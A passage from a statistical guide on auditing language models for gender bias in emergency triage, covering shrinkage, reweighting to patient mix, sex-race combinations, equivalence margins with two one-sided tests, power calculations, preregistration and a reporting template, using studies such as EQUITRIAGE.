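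*MESD* (2026), a method for comparing AI explanations across groups, uses a simpler weight, n / (n + λ). Near parity, SE² is about 4 divided by the number of flips, so the two weights are about equal if n is the number of flips and λ is 4 / τ². With τ = 0.5, the estimate for a subgroup with 16 flips moves halfway to the overall value.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that shrinkage usually makes the other corrections unnecessary. They reanalyzed a program for premature babies at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six with false-discovery control and five with Bonferroni. Shrinkage pulled the eight estimates toward each other. They acknowledge that this relies more on the statistical model, whose assumption that the subgroups resemble one another has to hold. Chest pain may differ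 from the other subgroups, and Young and Matthews named it in advance, so it makes sense to report its unshrunk ratio first. Shrinkage is more useful for a surprising ratio in a large table.

### Combining subgroups to match real patients

The natural way to combine subgroups is to add their counts, because averaging their ratios would ignore how many flips each ratio is based on. Gemini's three age groups have about 237, 174 and 218 flips against the female version and 260, 105 and 103 against the male version. The totals of 629 and 468 give the overall ratio of 1.34.

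Summed counts describe the audit's sample, however, and a hospital's patients may be quite different. In the sample used by Young and Matthews, 16.8% of the cases were at level 1, compared with 5.9% of the hospital's stays. To correct for this, multiply the flips at each level by that level's share of real patients divided by its share of the sample, then add them up:

**reweighted ratio = (sum of weight × f) / (sum of weight × m)**

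Level 1 cases get a weight of 5.9 / 16.8 = 0.35, and all other cases get a weight of 94.1 / 83.2 = 1.13. With these weights, Gemini's ratio falls from 1.34 to (0.35 × 75 + 1.13 × 554) / (0.35 × 37 + 1.13 × 432), or about 1.30.

This is only a partial correction. More than half of the hospital's stays (53.6%) were at level 3 and only 0.2% were at level 5, but levels 2 to 5 average about 21% of the sample each. A full reweighting would probably give level 3 two to three times its current weight and level 5 almost none. It would also have to match the hospital's mix of complaints, since chest pain, where DeepSeek leans most, makes up only 8% of real stays. Young and Matthews don't publish the counts needed for this.

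Reweighting usually widens the interval, because a few heavily weighted cases can determine the result. A bootstrap should draw cases separately within each level and apply the weights in every resample. The reweighted net difference is simpler to calculate. It is the sum of the levels' net differences, each multiplied by that level's share of real patients.

### Combining sex and race

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of sex and race directly. They took cases from a public sample of 205 patients at the same Boston hospital and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they removed cases with too little data, 190 cases and 2,280 versions remained. Seven models then assigned ESI levels.

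Three models treated women and men significantly differently on average, and all three rated women as more urgent. The average gap was 0.11 levels for GPT-4o-mini, 0.16 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.27 for Claude 3 Sonnet. These gaps can't be converted to F/M ratios from the published averages.

GPT-4o-mini's average gap between men and women differed greatly by race. White men received an average level of 3.05 and White women 2.75, a gap of 0.29 levels. Black men and Black women both averaged 2.58. The gap among White patients was nearly three times the overall gap, so an audit limited to either group would have misjudged the overall gap.

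Lee and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that sex differences are more pronounced in some racial groups. They used a Friedman test, which checks whether several versions of the same cases differ at all. They applied it to combinations of sex and race, so the result can be significant when only race matters. For Llama 3.1 70B, the result was significant, but the average gap between women and men was no more than 0.03 levels in any racial group. A direct test would calculate the female-minus-male gap for the White and Black versions of each case, subtract one gap from the other, and bootstrap the cases.

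Their statement that White men were the least favored group in all seven models also conflicts with their averages. White men had the highest average triage level, meaning the lowest priority, in only three models, including one tie. GPT-4o gave the least urgent ratings to American Indian patients of both sexes.

When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the average gap between women and men vanished, and the gap for White patients shrank from 0.29 levels to 0.06. They conclude that reasoning reduces bias. Young and Matthews found that step-by-step reasoning made four of their five models flip far more often. Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. The studies also used different models and prompts.

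With 12 combinations and 190 cases, some estimates will be extreme by chance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates all the groups together in one regression instead of one at a time, so each group's estimate also uses data from the others. This method gives reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. It can also test whether a simpler model, such as one with a single effect of sex and a single effect of race, fits the data.

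## Judging and reporting a small asymmetry

Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super both have a baseline F/M ratio of 0.92. Mistral's 95% interval, [0.82, 1.03], includes 1, and Nemotron's, [0.87, 0.98], does not. Someone who checked only whether each interval includes 1 would report a lean against men in Nemotron and none in Mistral, although both models' flips lean equally far and Nemotron's interval is narrower because it has more flips.

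An interval that includes 1 does not show parity. Mistral's interval also includes 0.82, which means 122 flips against the male version for every 100 against the female version. Small audits easily produce intervals that include 1, and an audit of ten pairs would find "no significant bias" in almost any model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether shrinking a model changes its performance, rules out this mistake in advance: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

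An interval can exclude 1 even when the lean is too small to matter. With 100,000 flips, even a ratio of 1.02 would have an interval that excludes 1. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, similarly notes that with its 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter would look statistically significant.

### Equivalence margins and two one-sided tests

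To show that a lean is negligible, an auditor first has to decide how large a lean would matter, a limit called the equivalence margin. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), assumes that the lean is at least as large as the margin and checks whether the data rule this out.

TOST reverses the burden of proof. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains why that suits fairness audits. Under an ordinary significance test, a model passes unless the audit finds a statistically significant difference, so a biased model can pass a small audit and a nearly even-handed one can fail a huge audit. Under TOST, a small audit can't show that a model is fair, and extra data make it easier for a fair model to pass.

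Take an illustrative margin of 0.80 to 1.25 for the F/M ratio. The two limits are reciprocals, so they allow equal leans in both directions. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio is 1.11, and the standard error of its logarithm is about 0.066. The two tests work as follows:

1. **Could the true ratio be 1.25 or more?** The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223 and that of 1.11 is 0.104. The gap is 1.8 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04.
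2. **Could it be 0.80 or less?** The logarithm of 0.80 is -0.223. The gap is 5.0 standard errors, and the p-value is far below 0.001.
3. **Are both p-values below 0.05?** They are, so GPT-4.1-Nano passes.

Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end of the interval. GPT-4.1-Nano's 90% interval, about 1.00 to 1.24, is just inside the margin, but its 95% interval, 0.98 to 1.27, extends outside it. An auditor can require the stricter 95% interval, which halves the risk of wrongly passing a model whose true ratio is at the limit, but has to choose the level before seeing the results.

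### Five possible verdicts

Combining the ordinary 95% interval with the 90% interval for equivalence gives five verdicts.

| Verdict | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lean | Excludes 1 | Entirely outside the margin |
| Lean of uncertain importance | Excludes 1 | Partly inside, partly outside |
| Detectable but within the margin | Excludes 1 | Entirely inside |
| Equivalent | Includes 1 | Entirely inside |
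| Unresolved | Includes 1 | Partly inside, partly outside |

The next table applies them to the baseline results Young and Matthews published for the five models in EQUITRIAGE. The 90% intervals come from the usual formula.

| Model | F/M ratio [95% interval] | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 [1.90, 2.44] | [1.94, 2.39] | Clear lean |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 [1.19, 1.52] | [1.21, 1.48] | Lean of uncertain importance |
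| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 [0.87, 0.98] | [0.87, 0.97] | Detectable but within the margin |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.92 [0.82, 1.03] | [0.84, 1.01] | Equivalent |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.11 [0.98, 1.27] | [1.00, 1.24] | Equivalent, narrowly |

None of the five is unresolved at baseline, though GPT-4.1-Nano would be if the auditor required the 95% interval to fit. Gemini's result under the blind prompt is unresolved, with only 51 flips and a 90% interval from 0.77 to 1.93.

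An auditor can also calculate the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For an F/M ratio, this is the end of the 90% interval further from 1, inverted if below 1. The data rule out leans stronger than 1.24 to 1 for GPT-4.1-Nano, 1.20 to 1 for Mistral and 1.14 to 1 for Nemotron. The evidence that the ratio is close to parity is therefore strongest for Nemotron, even though it is the only one of the three with a statistically significant lean.

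Readers can compare these figures with any margin they prefer. But a margin chosen from the data can't be used to certify a model, because any model passes if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and reserves "equivalence" for margins fixed in advance. When a bound is wider than any defensible margin, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. The verdicts in the table are illustrative because Young and Matthews set no threshold for the F/M ratio, and their plan did not include the margin of 0.80 to 1.25.

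### A margin on the net difference

The verdict on Nemotron changes if the margin applies to the net difference. The table uses a margin of 2 percentage points either way. Its third column shows the net difference at which each model's ratio would reach 1.25 or 0.80. That difference is always one-ninth of the model's flip rate.

| Model | Net difference [90% interval], in points | Net difference at the ratio margin | Verdict with a 2-point margin |
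|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +4.4 [3.8, 5.0] | 1.3 | Clear lean |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +1.7 [1.1, 2.3] | 1.3 | Lean of uncertain importance |
| Nemotron-3-Super | -1.8 [-2.9, -0.7] | 4.9 | Lean of uncertain importance |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | -0.5 [-1.1, 0.1] | 1.4 | Equivalent |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | +0.5 [0.0, 1.1] | 1.1 | Equivalent |

The ratio margin allows Nemotron a net difference of 4.9 points but GPT-4.1-Nano only 1.1, because Nemotron flips more than four times as often. Nemotron passes on the ratio but does not pass with a 2-point margin on the net difference. If that margin is raised to 2.5 points, Gemini passes and Nemotron still does not, which reverses their order on the ratio.

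Noise can also help a model pass a ratio margin. Suppose random inconsistency added 2,000 flips in each direction to DeepSeek's baseline result. The surplus against the female version would still be about 410 pairs, but the ratio would fall from 2.15 to 1.17, with a 90% interval of [1.12, 1.23]. DeepSeek would then pass a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 by becoming less reliable. Added noise only makes a margin on the net difference harder to pass.

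A margin on the net difference can also miss a lean, since a model that flips its decision in only 1% of pairs passes a 2-point margin even if every flip goes against women. An auditor who can set only one margin should still set it on the net difference, which is closer to the number of patients affected, and report the ratio beside it.

### Who should set the margin, and on what grounds

A developer who wants a model to pass has a reason to prefer a wide margin. Emergency clinicians and patients at the hospital that plans to use the model are better placed to choose the margin, because they will live with the consequences. A regulator could also choose it on behalf of many hospitals. Either way, the margin should be set before anyone runs the audit.

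The best basis for choosing a margin is its consequences for patients. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 emergency visits a year, half of them by women. If the audited cases resemble its patients, a net difference of 2 points would mean that about 500 more women a year are rated less urgent than are rated more urgent because of their gender. The hospital's clinicians can then judge how serious a one-level change would be. They might accept 2 points between levels 4 and 5 but only a fraction of a point between levels 2 and 3, where a delay can be dangerous. One overall margin can't reflect this difference, so it makes sense to set a stricter one for flips across the line between levels 2 and 3.

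Margins could also come from existing rules. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* takes its margins from tolerances in regulators' guidance. The four-fifths rule and the fair-housing rule of thumb would give 0.80 and 1.25, but they apply to ratios of outcome rates. These are usually much closer to 1 than F/M ratios from the same data, as in the toy set. The nearest limit in EQUITRIAGE is the 3 points that Young and Matthews allowed for the gap in undertriage rates. If this were the margin for the net difference, every model except DeepSeek would pass, Nemotron only narrowly.

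A margin can also be based on how much people's judgments already vary. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of language models that label data alongside human annotators, estimates its margin from the natural variation among the humans. This works well for testing whether a model can replace a person, but it is a poor basis for a fairness margin. Two nurses may often disagree without either leaning against women, so a margin based on their disagreement would be far too wide. Basing it on how far the nurses themselves lean would build any existing bias into the standard.

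No finite audit can show that a lean is exactly zero, so an audit without a stated margin still has an unstated one, which depends on how many pairs the auditor tested. If the margin is stated, people who find it too generous, including those who object to any margin because they consider no amount of discrimination acceptable, can at least see it and argue for a smaller one. Reporting results for several margins makes this easier. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its main margin at 5 percentage points and also gave results for a strict margin of 3 and a lenient one of 7.

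### How many flips an audit needs

The power of an audit is its chance of detecting a lean of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach it with a 95% interval, the true log ratio has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to exclude parity, plus 0.84 so that chance spoils the result only one time in five. For a true ratio R, this gives:

**flips needed = (2.80 / ln R)² × (1 + R)² / R**

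The number of pairs then depends on how often the model flips. The last column assumes a flip rate of 12%, about the same as DeepSeek's.

| True F/M ratio | Flips needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 200 | 1,700 |
| 1.25 | 640 | 5,300 |
| 1.10 | 3,460 | 29,000 |
| 1.05 | 13,200 | 110,000 |

Halving a ratio's distance from parity roughly quadruples the number of flips needed to detect it. An 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.10 requires 3,460 flips, twice as many as are needed for the confidence interval around an observed ratio of 1.10 to exclude 1. An audit planned around the smaller number would miss a true ratio of 1.10 half the time.

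The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true lean that an audit of a given size has an 80% chance of finding. It is 2.80 standard errors, or a ratio of about exp(5.6 / √flips). For GPT-4.1-Nano, with roughly 930 flips, the minimum detectable ratio is 1.20. If the model's true ratio were 1.10, only about three in ten audits of this size would detect the lean. When a report gives the minimum detectable effect next to a non-significant result, readers can see which leans the audit was likely to miss.

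Showing equivalence requires a separate sample-size calculation. If a model has no lean, an audit needs about 690 flips for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 0.80 to 1.25. If the true ratio is 1.10, it needs about 1,500, because 1.10 is much closer to the upper limit. The plan should therefore allow for a small real lean instead of assuming perfect parity.

### Three studies of small differences

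Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health shows how little a non-significant result can mean. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers ran 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for 960 responses, and *Nature Medicine* published the study online in February 2026. The main gender comparison used only the 224 responses to clear-cut cases that needed care within 48 hours. The tool undertriaged in 19 of 112 responses for women (17.0%) and 16 of 112 for men (14.3%). The odds ratio, which allows for differences between cases, was 1.96 [0.51, 7.53]. In borderline cases, the tool changed its advice in 22 of 240 responses for women and 18 of 240 for men, an odds ratio of 1.38 [0.63, 3.06].

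Neither difference is significant, but both intervals are far too wide to fit inside a margin of 0.80 to 1.25. The width of the first interval implies a standard error of 0.69 on the log scale, so the smallest odds ratio the study had an 80% chance of detecting was about 6.8. For the borderline cases it was about 3.1. In their reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the wide interval for race reflected few events "rather than demonstrated equity". The result for gender has the same counts and interval, so the same caution applies and the verdict on gender is "unresolved".

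The number of responses makes the study look larger than it was. One reviewer pointed out that 960 responses are not really 960 tests if changing the patient's details rarely changes the answer. The undertriage figures support this, since 28 of the 35 undertriaged responses in the gender comparison came from 32 runs of a single asthma scenario. The tool undertriaged that scenario almost every time, so gender could make little difference to the result, and more runs of it would hardly help to measure one.

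In a November 2026 audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews tested for equivalence. They asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decide on opioids. They described each patient as a man or woman of one of four races, either explicitly or through a name, and compared each version with the same case describing a White man. They called two versions equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lay within 1 point of zero for pain or 10 percentage points of zero for opioid decisions.

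All 574 differences in pain ratings passed with the 1-point margin, which is half of a clinically important change. That change comes from tracking individual patients with chronic pain over time, and Young and Matthews acknowledge that the margin is generous for comparing groups. They therefore tried tighter margins on the 238 comparisons from the larger of their two case sets, 50 cases written by a clinician. All 238 passed at half a point, and 237 passed at a quarter of a point. These results are much stronger evidence that any differences are small than a lack of significance would be. In the comparisons of women with men, which they label exploratory, pain ratings were not consistently higher for either sex.

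The opioid results were weaker. In the same 50 cases, 229 of 238 differences in offering an opioid passed the 10-point margin, but only 170 passed at 5 points. Some also passed more easily because nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another patient to be offered one more often.

Young and Matthews' first study, with only six cases, shows why the minimum detectable effect depends on the unit of analysis. When they treated each pair of answers as independent, the minimum detectable differences for strong opioids were 4 to 14 percentage points. When they resampled whole cases, the 95% intervals extended as far as -25 and +20 points. The 4-to-14-point figures apply only to those six cases. For opioid prescribing in general, Young and Matthews rightly describe the result as an absence of evidence.

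The third study, *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* (Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues, 2026), compared how long women and men waited to see a triage nurse across 30,447 adult visits to a Jerusalem hospital. Women waited 10.9 minutes on average and men 10.3. The difference of 0.6 minutes [0.30, 0.90] was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the researchers judged it too small to plausibly affect care. About 99.2% of both women and men saw the nurse within an hour.

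Hindiyeh and colleagues set no margin in advance. They note that some experts consider a delay of more than about five minutes potentially meaningful for sicker patients, but that no validated threshold exists. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure here, because the whole interval is below one minute and any margin of a minute or more would give the same verdict: detectable but within the margin. The average could still hide longer delays for a few patients. The study also measured the wait for triage and not the level that the nurse assigned, so it provides no evidence on whether women and men with the same symptoms got the same level. (Its percentages for triage within 15 minutes don't match its printed counts, so the averages in minutes are the safer result.)

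### Fixing the plan in advance

An auditor who chooses the margin, the statistic or the subgroups after seeing the results can usually find a combination that gives the verdict they prefer. Preregistration, or recording the plan before collecting data, prevents this or at least makes it visible. For an F/M ratio, the plan should fix the main statistic, the margin, the confidence level, the resampling unit, the subgroups and the number of pairs.

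EQUITRIAGE is a good example of how to report a change of plan. Young and Matthews' fourth hypothesis was that at least one change of prompt would reduce bias. After a pilot with Gemini and Nemotron, they stopped judging this by the demographic parity difference, which was already within its limit for both models, and switched to the flip rate and the F/M ratio. They made the switch before running DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, and labeled it a post-hoc modification. Readers can therefore treat the new criterion as fixed in advance for those three models, but not for the two pilot models.

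The new criterion also shows why a plan needs a margin. It requires a prompt to lower the flip rate or move the ratio closer to parity, without reducing the weighted kappa (agreement with the nurses' levels) by more than 0.05. It doesn't specify how far the ratio has to move. Under the blind prompt, Mistral's ratio went from 0.92 to 0.93 and its kappa fell by 0.04. That change literally meets the criterion, but it is far too small to distinguish from chance, and Young and Matthews sensibly don't count it as a success.

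The pain audit was not preregistered, and Young and Matthews added the equivalence tests to its first study after a review of the first draft. A smaller problem they report was that all the comparisons shared the random draws used to compute their p-values, so adding a model to the analysis changed the p-values of the models already in it. Between two interim runs, one adjusted p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data had not changed. They fixed this by giving each comparison its own random seed and using 20 times as many draws. An auditor whose verdict depends on a borderline bootstrap interval should take the same precautions.

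### A reporting template

The template below lists what a reader needs to check a verdict or reach a different one. The right-hand column gives the entries for GPT-4.1-Nano's baseline result, using the counts reconstructed earlier.

| Item | Example: GPT-4.1-Nano |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt, temperature and service | GPT-4.1-Nano, baseline prompt, temperature 0, OpenRouter |
| What the swap changes | Gender and first name |
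| Counts | f about 490, m about 440, N = 9,346 |
| Flip rate | 9.9% [9.3, 10.5] |
| F/M ratio | 1.11 [0.98, 1.27] |
| Net difference | +0.5 points [-0.1, 1.2] |
| Interval method and resampling unit | Percentile bootstrap of pairs, 10,000 resamples; formula for the net difference |
| Noise floor | Not measured for this prompt; 4.8% on identical texts under the blind prompt |
| Margin, and when it was set | 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio, 2 points for the net difference; both set after the results |
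| 90% intervals | Ratio [1.00, 1.24]; net difference [0.0, 1.1] |
| Minimum detectable ratio | 1.20 |
| Subgroups and other prompts that differ | Ratio of 1.68 at age 65 and over; 0.80 when told to ignore demographics |
| Patient outcomes | None linked to the flips |

The report should also state the direction in words, such as "Flips more often made the female version less urgent". "Women were undertriaged" goes beyond what a flip can show. Young and Matthews describe their counts as disagreements within a model, "not validated clinical harm estimates". A claim of harm would need evidence that the less urgent level was wrong, and that patients given it waited longer or fared worse.

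In prose, the completed template might read:

GPT-4.1-Nano assigned ESI levels to 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The two versions received different levels in 9.9% of pairs. The female version was rated less urgent in about 490 of these pairs and the male version in about 440, a ratio of 1.11 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.27) and a net difference of 0.5 percentage points (-0.1 to 1.2). The intervals assume that pairs are independent. The 90% interval for the ratio, 1.00 to 1.24, falls just inside a margin of 0.80 to 1.25, but the margin was chosen after the results were known, so this does not show that the model is even-handed. Some of the differences in level are probably noise, which the audit did not measure for this prompt. The lean against women was stronger among patients aged 65 and over (1.68) than overall. When the prompt included an instruction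 to ignore demographics, the model leaned against men (0.80). The audit did not link these differences to patient outcomes or estimate harm.
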